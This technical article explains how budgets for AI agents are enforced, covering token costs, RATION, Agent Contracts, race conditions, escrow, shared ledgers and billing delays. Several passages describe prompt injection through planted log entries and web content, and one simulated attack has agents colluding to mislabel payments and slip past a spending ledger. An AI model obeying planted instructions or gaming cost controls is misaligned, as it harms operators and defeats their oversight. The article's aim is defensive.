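Many agent frameworks let the developer cap the number of steps or tool calls. Such a cap stops endless loops, but some steps can use far more resources than others. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* similarly notes that a 50-millisecond request and a 90-second request each count as one unit.

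Steps also tend to become more expensive during a task. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with each model call, so each call has more input than the one before. If every step adds *d* tokens to the conversation, then *n* calls resend this many tokens in total:

```
0 + d + 2d + … + (n − 1)d  =  d × n(n − 1) / 2
```

If each step adds 5,000 tokens, an agent that makes ten calls resends 225,000 tokens, which cost 90 cents at the normal input price of Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that makes twenty calls resends 950,000 tokens, which cost $3.80. Doubling the number of steps more than quadruples this part of the bill. Caching lowers the price of repeated text, but the number of resent tokens still grows with the square of the step count.

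A token limit is closer to a spending limit, but it can also mislead. In an example from Anthropic, an agent makes three requests during a task. The task budget counts the 15,000 tokens the model writes and the 4,000 that come from tools, for a total of 19,000. It doesn't count text that the client resends, although the provider bills for it. At Opus 5.5's normal prices, the three requests would cost about 38 cents. A task with 1,000 tokens from the model and 18,000 from one tool call would use the same amount of the budget but cost about 9 cents, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

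Rate limits do not prevent a large bill either. Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Opus 5.5 are 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. An agent that used both in full would spend $16 a minute and reach the lowest tier's $500 monthly cap in about half an hour.

A step limit also limits spending if each step has a maximum cost. Twenty calls that cost at most 20 cents each can't cost more than $4 in total. Without a maximum cost per call, a limit of 20 calls doesn't cap the bill.

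### From a user's request to a rule

Users often state limits in ordinary language, as in "pay these invoices, but don't spend more than $500 in total". *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) turns such sentences into rules a program can enforce. Before the agent starts, a language model called the Provisioner extracts three kinds of constraint from the request: permitted values (such as an email recipient), limits on a single action, and limits on a total. It attaches each constraint to a tool and, where necessary, to one of the tool's arguments.

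An ordinary program, the Risk Monitor, then checks every tool call. For the invoices, with *S* as the sum of the payments so far and *a* as the next payment, the rule would be:

```
before the payment:  S + a ≤ 500, or block the payment
after the payment:   S becomes S + a
```

After payments of $200 and $250, *S* is $450. The monitor blocks a payment of $80 but would allow one of $50. As with the $3 searches earlier, the test includes the price, so *S* can't overshoot the limit as long as the agent makes one payment at a time.

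The monitor can only enforce the rules the Provisioner has written. If the model turns "$500 in total" into a limit on each payment, the monitor will enforce that incorrect limit. If the agent can spend money through two tools, a limit attached to only one won't restrict spending through the other. Showing users the extracted rule before the task starts would let them catch many such mistakes.

RATION also limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the tokens used, which users rarely mention. It sets these thresholds based on past runs of similar tasks. Du and colleagues give the example of a malicious log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

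These thresholds are soft. By default, each is set at the 95th percentile, so about one in twenty normal runs would exceed it, and a hard stop would interrupt legitimate work. When a call would exceed the threshold, the monitor holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. If the threshold starts at 10 calls, an agent that persists gets past 100 after six such prompts. The mechanism can make an agent notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't cap the number of calls the agent can make.

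Du and colleagues tested the system against instructions that attackers hid in web pages, files and other outside content. On DTap, the hardest of four sets of tests, RATION reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent, and on the other three the share was at most 1.4 per cent. The agents still completed most of the tasks they could complete without the protection. These results combine all the kinds of rule, so they don't show how reliably the Provisioner extracts a spending limit.

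### Telling the agent or stopping it

An operator can tell an agent how much budget remains and rely on it to economise, or have an outside program stop it at the limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines the two. Each contract states the task, the resources and time the agent may use, and the conditions for success. The agent receives regular updates on its remaining budget. An outside monitor adds up the agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent when it reaches a limit, whether or not it cooperates.

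Their main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, another tested it, and the two repeated this until the tests passed or they ran out of attempts. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. With the contract, they had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and could see their remaining budget. Without it, they had six rounds, no token limit and no information about their usage.

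| Average per problem | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90 per cent. Of 70 problems, the agents solved 37 with the contract and 42 without it. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), but with so few problems a real loss is also possible.

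No run with a contract in Ye and Tan's experiment can have reached the 50,000-token limit, because a single such run would have made the variance at least three times as large as they report. The token limit therefore never stopped an agent, so the savings must come from the other things the experiment changed, such as the lower limit on rounds and the information about the budget.

Fewer calls explain only part of the drop in token use, because the number of calls fell by half while the tokens per call fell from about 3,850 to 770. Agents that knew their budget may have written less, or shorter runs may have avoided late calls with long histories. A test with the same limit on rounds in both conditions would separate these effects.

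The outside monitor did act in another experiment, in which three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. One agent had used 56,000 tokens, 40 per cent over its budget of 40,000, by the time the monitor halted it. The monitor updates its count after each call (a post-update), so it can refuse the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding the budget.

A third experiment compared levels of effort on 50 logic puzzles. Agents with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70 per cent, and agents with medium reasoning and a 90-second limit solved 86 per cent. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between resources and quality. But the time limits alone might explain the 16-point difference, since 26 per cent of the first group ran out of time and 10 per cent of the second did, which is also a 16-point gap.

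An agent that knows its budget is running low can write up its findings before it runs out, whereas the agent in Avilla's demonstration had written nothing when its session paused. But Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded the budgets in their instructions when those budgets were tight. It therefore makes sense to tell the agent its budget and also have a monitor enforce a hard limit, with the stated budget set below that limit. If the hard limit is $10 and the agent is told it has $8, it still has $2 to finish its work after spending the $8.

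### Should limits be hard by default?

Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that every service that charges by use should cut customers off at a set amount by default. Coding agents make it easy to start programs that cost money, and a warning email sent at midnight doesn't stop the spending until somebody reads it and acts. Willison expects most people and businesses would prefer errors to an unexpected $10,000 bill. Those who disagree could tick a box to remove the cap and accept the charges.

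Ye and Tan describe the kind of accident that Willison has in mind. In late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost the team $47,000. The team had neither a hard spending limit nor an alert. A limit of $1,000 would have prevented almost all of the loss. An alert could have saved about $43,000 if somebody had stopped the agents after the first day, assuming they spent at an even rate of about $4,300 a day.

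Most current products still let customers decide whether to have a limit. OpenAI customers have to turn on the hard limit, AWS customers have to create one, and a run in Docker's software has no budget unless the developer adds one. Anthropic's tier caps are closer to what Willison wants because they apply automatically. But they are the same for every customer in a tier, and a $500 cap still allows a large bill for a weekend project.

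One argument against hard limits is that stopping a live service can cost more than the overspending. Suppose an online shop earns $500 an hour through an AI assistant, and heavy demand pushes the assistant's costs $20 an hour above plan. If a hard limit stops the assistant for eight hours overnight, the shop loses $4,000 in earnings to avoid $160 in overspending. But if the extra cost comes from an agent stuck in a loop that spends $1,250 an hour, eight hours without a limit cost $10,000 and earn nothing. A spending limit can't distinguish the two cases because costs rise in both.

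AWS's rules show how disruptive a stop can be. AWS recommends its spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable. It doesn't let customers set a limit below its estimate of their likely spending, so that normal variation won't trigger a pause. If the customer does nothing for 90 days after a pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. An optional control stops the most expensive resources about four days before the limit is reached. For a custom AI model with reserved capacity, this means deleting the model, which the customer then has to retrain.

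Much of this harm depends on what a hard limit does when it is reached, rather than on the limit being hard. Google's spend caps delete nothing and affect one service, and Anthropic's session budget pauses a single run that can resume later. Such a limit causes little more than a delay for an agent that works in the background, so Willison's default fits it well. A live service needs a hard limit well above its normal spending. An operator whose assistant normally costs $1,000 a month could cap each conversation at $2, set an alert at $1,500 and put the hard monthly limit at $5,000. A stuck conversation would then end at about $2, and in a busy month the operator would get an email long before spending was high enough to cause an outage.

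## What goes wrong when several agents draw on one balance at the same time?

A project-wide limit usually covers many agents and conversations that spend from one balance. The bounds given earlier for each update timing assumed a single user who makes one call at a time. When calls overlap, two of them can pass the check using the same money, because each reads the balance before the other has reduced it. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on the order in which the overlapping steps run.

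### Two calls on one phonecard

Under the phonecard rule described earlier, the system works out the allowed time when a call starts and charges the card when it ends. Suppose a card holds 10, a minute costs 1, and the system cuts callers off after their allowed time. Two people who share the card start calls a few seconds apart:

| Step | First call | Second call | Card balance |
|---|---|---|---|
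| 1 | Reads 10, may last 10 minutes | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10, may last 10 minutes | 10 |
| 3 | Lasts 10 minutes | Lasts 10 minutes | 10 |
| 4 | Post-update subtracts 10 | | 0 |
| 5 | | Post-update subtracts 10 | −10 |

Both calls obeyed the rule, yet the callers got 20 minutes from a card that could pay for ten.

A negative balance reveals overspending, but simultaneous calls can also overspend without making the balance negative. If the system updates the card by reading the balance, calculating the new one and writing it back, both calls can read 10 and write 0. The card then shows the same balance as it would after one call. Database engineers call this a lost update. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with two copies of a budget that has one unit left. Each copy allows a purchase and writes 0, so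 the balance is still 0 when the copies later synchronise, even though two purchases were made.

Charging the card during the calls reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it. When the card holds 1, both calls can pass the test for another minute, and the balance ends at −1.

A pre-update can fail too if the test and the subtraction are separate steps. Suppose an agent has $4 left and sends two $3 searches at once. Both requests read $4 and pass the test, the ledger subtracts $3 twice, and the balance ends at −$2.

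### How far parallel calls can overshoot

The bound for a post-update extends to overlapping calls if the operator limits how many can run at once. Let *n* be the maximum number of simultaneous calls, *B* the spending limit, *S* the recorded spending and *c_max* the most one call can cost. The system admits a call while *S* is below *B*, and records its cost as soon as it ends.

When the system admits its last call, recorded spending is still below *B*. The only costs missing from the record are those of the calls now running, and there are at most *n* of them, including the new one.

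```
recorded when the last call starts:   S < B
cost of the calls then running:       at most n × c_max
total when all of them have ended:    less than B + n × c_max
```

With *n* = 1, this is the earlier bound of *B + c_max*. For the agent with $10 and calls of up to $2, the bound grows quickly:

| Calls at once | Total spending stays below |
|---|---|
| 1 | $12 |
| 5 | $20 |
| 50 | $110 |

The worst case with five calls occurs when recorded spending is $9.99 and the agent starts all five at once. If each call costs $2, the total reaches $19.99. Without a limit on simultaneous calls, the total has no upper bound, so the cap on simultaneous connections that some gateways offer also helps limit spending.

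The same reasoning applies to ongoing updates. If each call spends at a rate of at most *ρ* and the system reads its meter every *Δ* seconds, then each of the *n* calls can add at most *ρΔ* after its last reading. The total stays below *B + nρΔ*. If 50 parallel calls each spend up to 5 cents a second and the system reads each meter every ten seconds, they can overshoot the balance by up to $25.

An operator could prevent the overshoot under a post-update by admitting new calls only while *S* is at most *B − n × c_max*. With three parallel calls, that threshold is $4, so the agent might have to stop at $4.01 with $5.99 unspent, even if no other call is running. A reservation leaves less money unspent because it sets money aside only for open calls.

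### Three sub-agents and a limit of 60 units

Khan reproduced the race with real model calls. In each trial, three sub-agents shared a limit of 60 units of $0.00001 each, or $0.0006 in total, and each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The faulty version, written in Python, checked whether an estimate of 31 units fitted under the limit, made the call, and then recorded the actual cost of 23 units.

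All three sub-agents ran the check before any of them had recorded a cost. They spent 69 units ($0.00069), 15 per cent over the limit. This race can happen on a single processor. Python's asyncio library runs one piece of code at a time, but it switches to another sub-agent whenever one is waiting for a reply, and here each sub-agent waited after running the check and before recording its cost.

Khan compared this version with four others, running 30 trials of each:

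| Version | Limit | Calls admitted | Average spending | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 units | 3 of 3 | 69 units | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 units | 1 of 3 | 23 units | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in advance | 60 units | 0 of 3 | 0 units | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in advance | 100 units | 3 of 3 | 69 units | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 units | 1 of 3 | 1 unit | 0 of 30 |

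The trials were nearly deterministic, because Khan set the model to give the same answer each time and the program switched between sub-agents in the same order. The 30 overshoots are therefore closer to one result repeated 30 times. They show how the race works, but not how often it happens in practice.

Whether the faulty version overspends depends on the limit. In further runs with limits of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units, it overspent only at 50 and 60, because three calls use 69 units in total. A developer who tested the code with a limit of 100 would have found nothing wrong.

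The safe versions refused work that the budget could have covered. With a lock and a reservation, the first sub-agent reserved 31 units, and the second was refused because another 31 would have brought the total to 62, above the limit of 60. Once the first call had settled at 23 units, a second reservation would have fit, bringing the total to 54. If the refused sub-agents had tried again, one of them could have run, for a total of 46 units. The third would still have been refused, correctly, because its call would have brought the total to 69.

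Splitting the budget in advance gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so nobody could make a call. With a limit of 100, each share was 33 units and all three calls went ahead. (The Rust versions with split budgets also use types that make the racy code fail to compile.)

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. That version used a much shorter prompt, and each call drew only 1 unit from the balance. Three calls would have drawn 3 units in total, which could not have exceeded the limit even without a lock. The only evidence that the lock worked is that just one of the three calls was admitted.

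### Testing and subtracting in one step

The direct remedy is an atomic check-and-debit. Many databases can do it in a single statement:

```
UPDATE ledger
SET    balance = balance - 3
WHERE  agent = 'research' AND balance >= 3
```

The database changes the row only if the balance is at least $3, and returns the number of rows it changed. The enforcement point forwards the call if one row changed and refuses it if none did. If two such statements arrive together when the balance is $4, the database runs one after the other. The first leaves $1, so the second changes nothing.

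The drawback is that all requests for one balance have to take turns. Some databases use a conditional write, which fails if the value has changed since the program read it, and the program then has to start again. In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015), Balegas, Serra and colleagues tested this method on a single counter. Half of all operations failed with 100 clients, and 90 per cent failed with 200. Each client paused for only a tenth of a second between operations, so agents whose calls take many seconds would collide far less often.

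Balegas and colleagues also tried sending all requests for a counter to one server, which processed them in order and saved many updates in a single write. This avoided the collisions and handled more operations per second than the database's ordinary counters, which don't enforce a limit.

Another remedy is a lock, which lets only one program at a time use the balance. If each agent held the lock throughout a 40-second model call, 50 agents would need more than half an hour to make one call each. The program should therefore hold the lock only while it checks the balance and records a reservation, then release it before the call starts, as the Python version in Khan's experiment did.

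Checking a budget without reserving the amount is not enough, as with the balance check in prepaid telephony. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, uses a preflight check only to reject operations too large for the budget, and a separate reservation to hold the amount. It applies each charge to the process that acts and to every process above it, so an agent can't escape its own limit by starting sub-agents.

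Reservations can also cause a deadlock, in which several programs wait for each other indefinitely. Suppose two agents share $10. Each has reserved $4 for the first half of a task and needs another $4 for the second half, but only $2 is left. If the ledger makes both agents wait for more money and neither returns its first $4, both wait forever. The ledger can safely hold a request it can't cover until other calls settle if the waiting agent has no open reservation. Otherwise, the request needs a time limit, or the agent should reserve the full $8 before it begins.

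### Escrow

Database researchers studied this problem long before AI agents, because many customers often order from the same stock. An ordinary database transaction locks each record it changes until the transaction finishes. This works for changes that take milliseconds, but not when a transaction has to wait for a distant computer or for a customer to decide.

In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil proposed locking an amount instead of the whole record. A transaction sets aside the amount it may need, and other transactions can keep using the rest. The name comes from business, where a company puts the money for a deal into a separate account and can still use its other funds.

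While transactions are open, the database can't know the final amount, since each may complete or be cancelled. It therefore keeps track of the lowest and highest values that could result. O'Neil works through an example that starts with 100 items in stock:

| Event | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Order 1 sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 asks for 50 on condition that 20 remain: refused | 50 | 100 |
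| Order 2 sets aside 20 on condition that 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| Order 1 asks for 20 more: refused | 30 | 100 |
| A supplier starts a delivery of 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Order 1 completes | 30 | 80 |
| Order 2 is cancelled | 50 | 80 |
| The delivery completes | 80 | 80 |

The database tests each order against the lowest value. Order 1's second request fails because it could leave only 10 items, and the database has already guaranteed order 2 that 30 will remain. The delivery of 30 items raises only the highest value, so nobody can sell those items until they arrive. For an agent's budget, this means the ledger shouldn't count a top-up until the payment has gone through.

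The database tests the worst case, so it can guarantee that any combination of the open transactions can complete, in any order. The reservation rule in the earlier section on unknown costs also tests the worst case, because it assumes that every open call will cost its full reservation.

The highest value also shows whether a refusal is final. With a balance of $2 and open reservations of $8, an agent that is refused $4 can try again later, but a request for $11 will fail even if every reservation is released, so the agent should change its plan. O'Neil has the database refuse at once in both cases and lets the program decide whether to retry. This avoids deadlocks. O'Neil reports that detecting them when many transactions each hold part of an amount is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

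The method also suits actions that need human approval. An agent can set aside $40 for a refund while a supervisor reviews it, and other agents can keep spending the rest of the balance.

### Splitting a balance between sites

So far, every request has reached the same ledger. But a company may run agents in several data centres and want the agents in each one to keep working if the connections between centres fail. One way to allow this is to give each data centre its own share of the budget. As long as none exceeds its share, the total can't exceed the limit.

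Balegas and colleagues built a data type called a bounded counter around this idea. It represents the difference between a counter and its limit as rights to spend, and divides those rights among sites. If each right is worth $1, a budget of $30 starts as 30 rights. The first site might keep ten and transfer ten to each of two others. If the three sites then spend $5, $4 and $2, they have $5, $6 and $8 left, which each can spend without contacting the others.

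Outdated information does no harm here. Only the site itself can spend its rights or give them away, so its count always includes every reduction. The count may not yet include rights that another site has just sent, so it can be too low but never too high.

A site that runs low on rights can get more from another site. In the tested version, it asks a site with more rights for half the difference between them. For example, a site with 2 rights asks a site with 8 for 3, which leaves both with 5. The sites make these transfers in the background, so most requests don't have to wait for them.

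Balegas and colleagues tested the design on Amazon data centres in the eastern and western United States and Europe. A round trip between centres took 80 to 163 milliseconds. With a single central counter, distant clients had to wait for a round trip at every update. Bounded counters let clients use their local data centre and, when traffic was light, took about 2 milliseconds longer than counters without a limit. Occasionally a request was slow because a site had to fetch more rights first, and this happened more often as the total ran out.

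The experiments also included the faulty method, in which each client reads the counter, checks it and then reduces it in a separate step. The counter started at 6,000. The number of reductions beyond the limit rose with the number of clients. The central counter and the bounded counters never went past the limit.

For model calls, this speed advantage usually matters little, because 160 milliseconds adds only 0.4 per cent to a 40-second call. A central ledger is also simpler and leaves no money stuck at the wrong site. Splitting the balance makes more sense when uses are small and very frequent, or when agents must keep working even if they can't reach the ledger.

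During a network failure, each site can still spend its own rights, but sites that can't reach each other can't transfer any. A site that has spent its $10 must refuse further requests even if the other two have $14 left between them.

Suppose two sites each have a record that $1 remains and is assigned to neither of them, and then the connection between them fails. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can both let either site approve a $1 purchase on its own and ensure that the sites together never spend more than $1.

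1. If only the first site receives a request, it has to approve it.
2. If only the second site receives a request, it has to approve it.
3. If both receive a request, neither can tell this apart from the case in which it alone received one. Both therefore approve, and they spend $2.

The argument holds even if no computer ever crashes. Deciding at random doesn't help, because both sites may still approve. The designer must either make the sites wait until they can coordinate or assign the dollar to one site in advance, in which case it may go unused.

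Splitting a balance works only if no two agents can spend the same part. If an agent with $5 gives two sub-agents copies of a credential with a $5 ceiling, they can spend $10 between them. Zhu and Wang point out that some systems for passing permissions between agents ensure that a sub-agent never gets a higher ceiling than its parent, but rely on other software to add up what all the sub-agents spend.

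The opposite mistake can occur when sub-agents' work is combined. Suppose two sub-agents report the same remaining $3 to a reviewing agent. If the reports are added together, the reviewer gets a budget of $6 when only $3 is left. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang's protocol records where each part of the budget came from. It merges two parts only if they don't overlap, and removes the originals in the same step.

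### Which uses can safely overlap

Two requests can run in any order without this protection if neither changes a value that the other reads or changes. Any number of accountants can open payroll files at once, because opening a file updates nothing. Customers can burn two different song lists at the same time because each list has its own count, but two burns of the same list conflict.

Requests from two agents with separate budgets can still conflict if the agents' team has a shared limit, because both requests change the team's total. Janicke, Cau and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Concurrent Enforcement of Usage Control Policies* that UCON rules be analysed for such dependencies in advance, so that a system can enforce independent rules in parallel.

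Some overlaps are harmless even though one use changes a value that the other reads. In the hospital example, if the system reads 4 just before another process records the nurse's fifth observation, it refuses the nurse only briefly. An outdated money balance, by contrast, lets agents overspend.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Giving each agent its own limit instead of a shared balance stops agents from competing for the same number, but it leaves their total unlimited. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates this setup with 50 agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000 and has a limit on how often it can order. The company will accept at most $250,000 of unrecoverable losses per trading day.

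In the simulation, the company recovers an average of 75 per cent of an order's value, for example by cancelling the order. The simulated day has 1,000 steps, and during 50 of them a price alert makes every agent a hundred times as likely to buy. The agents propose an average of about 125 orders during the alert and 24 during the rest of the day.

When only individual limits applied, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, by an average factor of 2.4, even though every order was within the rules.

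**The shared ledger.** Mohammadi's alternative charges each order to a ledger for the agent, one for its workflow (the group of agents working on the same process) and one for the company. In simplified form, the reservation algorithm is:

```
c = charge for the order, from a trusted pricing service
in one atomic step:
    if reserved + committed + c > B in any of the three ledgers, deny
    otherwise, add c to the reserved amount in all three
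```

The charge is 52 per cent of the order's value, and 95 per cent of orders lose less than that. A $20,000 order uses $10,400 of the budget. If the company's ledger already stands at $245,000, the system denies the order and leaves all three ledgers unchanged, even if the agent has plenty of its own allowance left. Because the check and the reservations form one atomic step, two agents can't both claim the last $10,400.

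With this ledger and a budget of $250,000, losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and averaged 0.48 times the limit. This average follows from the pricing, because a full ledger covers about $481,000 of orders and the company loses 25 per cent of that on average, or about $120,000.

Mohammadi then varied the number of agents but kept the company's limit at $250,000:

| Agents | Average losses with individual limits only | In dollars |
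|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | under $250,000 |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | $600,000 |
| 200 | 9.7 times | $2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 48 times | $12 million |

With the shared ledger, losses stayed near 0.48 times the limit for every number of agents tested. The factor of 48 is less surprising than it sounds, because losses under individual limits grow in proportion to the number of agents, and a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a higher limit. But someone would have to recalculate the individual limits whenever the number of agents changed.

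Splitting the budget equally would be safe but impractical. Each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, enough for an order of about $9,600. The median order is about $15,000, so most orders would fail even on a quiet day.

A circuit breaker stops all agents once observed losses reach the limit. Total losses came to 1.03 times the limit when loss data reached the breaker instantly, and 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived 50 steps late.

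The shared ledger also refused useful work. It let through all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14 per cent of those during it. Once orders during the alert had used up the budget, routine orders failed too until the next period. A larger budget admits more orders but weakens the protection. When the budget was twice the company's limit, losses were too high in up to 33 per cent of runs.

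In one test, a misbehaving workflow used up the shared budget, and another could do only 48 per cent of its normal work. Capping each workflow at 60 per cent of the budget raised this to 89 per cent. In another test, an authority could approve up to 50 additional orders per period. This let 93 per cent of orders after the alert go through and added $75,000 of exposure to losses, which the system recorded as approved exceptions.

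**Wrong charges.** The ledger limits total charges, not actual losses. When charges were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs, and the ledger did not show it. When charges were four times the correct amount, the agents could make only 5 per cent of their purchases by value. An operator would notice that quickly, so Mohammadi recommends setting charges too high when in doubt.

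Agents could also cheat by labelling final payments as refundable, because refundable payments carry a lower charge. In a test, agents working together this way moved $1 million, and losses exceeded the limit in 77 per cent of runs. In Mohammadi's design, trusted software therefore chooses the label instead of the agent, based on the tool and the request. If the software can't identify the type, it applies the highest matching charge.

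Individual limits let an attacker move the full $1.5 million by splitting it into small payments. The shared ledger stopped the attack at $459,000, however small the payments were, because it counts their value rather than their number.

The 52 per cent charge is based on the assumption that orders go wrong independently. If the event that makes all the agents buy also makes the goods hard to return, many orders go wrong together. When Mohammadi lowered the average recovery during the alert from 75 to 25 per cent, the average loss on those orders rose to 75 per cent of their value, well above the charge. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, although every ledger stayed within its budget.

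Raising the charge when an alert begins helps only if the system reacts almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses were still too high in 39 per cent of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not reacting. During the alert, the agents propose about 2.5 orders per step, which use up nearly $20,000 of budget per step at the median value. If $100,000 is left when the alert begins, it is gone in about five steps.

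The simulation assumes that agents react alike to a shared event. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. In one, AgentDojo, the testers planted instructions in material that agents read while working on different tasks. A given instruction led to the same outside action, such as a payment, in 84 per cent of runs on average. These runs were separate tests, not a working fleet, and they do not show that agents' losses rise together. Still, they make it unsafe to set charges as if 50 agents' orders were 50 independent decisions. A permanently higher charge would remove the need to detect an alert in time, but the ledger would also refuse more routine orders.

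## What goes wrong when an update arrives late?

The shared ledger in the last example records each charge before the order goes out. Many providers add up costs afterwards, so their limits depend on a stale value, a recorded total that doesn't yet include all use. Agents keep spending until the provider updates the total and the limit takes effect. This is why losses in Mohammadi's simulation ended at 2.2 times the circuit breaker's limit when loss data arrived late.

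### Three delays

Three delays separate a use from the stop it should cause:

- **From use to record.** The provider has to measure the use, price it and add it to the total. If it does this only when a call ends, the length of the call counts towards this delay.
- **From record to decision.** The system may compare the total with the limit only every few minutes.
- **From decision to stop.** The refusal has to reach every server that accepts requests.

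Let *D* be the sum of the three delays, *B* the limit and *ρ* the highest rate at which all the agents together can spend. When actual spending reaches *B*, the agents can keep making new requests for at most *D*. After that, up to *n* requests may still be running, each costing up to *c_max*.

```
actual spending reaches the limit:         B
spent before new requests stop:            at most ρ × D
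spent afterwards by running requests:      at most n × c_max
final total:                               at most B + ρD + n × c_max
```

With no delay, this bound is the same as the earlier one for parallel calls with a post-update. The new bound assumes that every update eventually arrives, which may not hold (see the next section).

Suppose a team's agents share a $100 limit and together spend up to $1 a minute. Costs take five minutes to reach the record, the system checks the total every two minutes, and a refusal takes three minutes to reach all servers. The agents can therefore keep spending for up to ten minutes after they reach the limit, and exceed it by $10. If five requests costing up to $2 each are still running at that point, they can add another $10, for a total of $120.

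Every minute of delay costs the same, whichever of the three delays it comes from. If the team checked the total every second instead of every two minutes, it would save only about $2, because the other two delays still add up to eight minutes.

### Google's spend caps

Google's spend caps shorten the first delay by using the estimated costs described earlier instead of waiting for actual costs. For agents that spend $10 a minute, a 24-hour delay would let through $14,400 in spending, compared with $100 for a ten-minute delay.

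When the estimate exceeds the cap, Google Cloud pauses new use of the service in that project. Requests already running finish, and the customer pays for them and for any excess that builds up before the pause takes effect. Resources that exist continuously, such as storage, keep costing money during the pause. If Google has no fast estimate for a service, the cap relies on actual costs, which take longer to arrive.

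In the preview described earlier, a block lasted until a person lifted it. Google Cloud's spend caps are now generally available and reset automatically each month, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They cover the Gemini API, Google's agent platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions.

Google's *Billing* documentation for the Gemini API confirms that the separate caps on projects are subject to the delay of about ten minutes mentioned earlier. It also warns that batch jobs and agent sessions can exceed a project's cap. These tasks run for a long time, so even one already under way can add a lot to the final bill.

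PPC Land (2026) reports that in August 2025 one developer's charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes, or $10 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute delay adds $100. A project with a $50 cap would end at $150, three times its cap, while a project with a $5,000 cap would be only 2 per cent over.

The case shows how fast charges can build up, but it doesn't show that the caps failed, because they did not exist yet. The charges came from a billing fault that Google acknowledged, and they appeared after the developer had deleted all the keys for the service. But real use can be just as expensive. As calculated earlier, an agent that fully used Anthropic's lowest standard rate limits for Claude Opus 5.5 would spend $16 a minute.

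### Stopping an agent by hand

An operator who notices a runaway agent might delete its API key, the credential its software uses to call the service, instead of waiting for the cap. Deleting the key removes the first two delays but not the third. Aikido Security measured how long Google API keys keep working after deletion. In each of ten trials, the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until valid responses stopped. The keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes and a maximum of 23, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*.

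At $10 a minute, 23 minutes of requests could cost up to $230, though probably less because some requests fail during this time. PPC Land reports that one minute after the key was deleted, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. An operator therefore can't conclude from one refused test request that the key has stopped working.

Aikido Security found that other Google credentials stopped working much sooner, after about one minute for a newer type of Gemini key and about five seconds for service account keys, so a long delay isn't inevitable at Google's scale. Google at first declined to change the behaviour but had reopened the report by 22 May 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

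### Why a lifted cap stays off

If a cap pauses a service that the operator still needs, the operator can lift it by hand. The cap then does not trigger again that month unless the operator raises its amount.

When an operator lifts a cap that has taken effect, Google turns it off for the rest of the month, because the month's total doesn't return to zero until the next month starts. Suppose a $100 cap takes effect when the total is $104. If the cap stayed active after being lifted, the total would still exceed it at the next check, and the service would pause again. If the operator instead raises the cap to $150, the total is below the cap, which can then limit spending again.

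The operator has to do this in two steps, because Google doesn't allow changes to a cap while it is pausing a service. Somebody who lifts the cap to let one job finish, and forgets to raise the amount, leaves the project without this cap until the next month. An agent that gets stuck in a loop a day later could then spend far more than $100. (Moving a project to another billing account also removes protection, because Google deletes the project's caps and lifts any that are in force.)

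### How age affects a decision

For a spending total, the maximum rate of spending limits how wrong an old value can be. Other attributes, such as a user's reputation, can rise or fall unpredictably, so a system can only estimate the chance that an old value is still good enough. *Influence of Attribute Freshness on Decision Making in Usage Control* (Krautsevich, Lazouski and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem for UCON, and two doctoral theses work through examples.

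Lazouski (2011), in *Access and Usage Control in Grid*, considers a service that runs jobs for users on shared computers. Each user has one of five reputation levels, and only users at the top two levels may submit a new job. A user's reputation rises one level when a job ends well, which happens 60 per cent of the time, and falls one level when a job ends badly, but it cannot go above the top level or below the bottom one.

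Suppose the last recorded reputation is the highest level, but the system has not yet received the results of some jobs. After one bad result the user would still qualify, but two bad results in a row would take the user down to the third level. With two results missing, the chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The same calculation for more missing results gives:

| Missing results | Chance that the user still qualifies | Chance that granting access is wrong |
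|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% |
| Very many | about 64% | about 36% |

The risk levels off because, after enough changes, the old value no longer helps to predict the current one.

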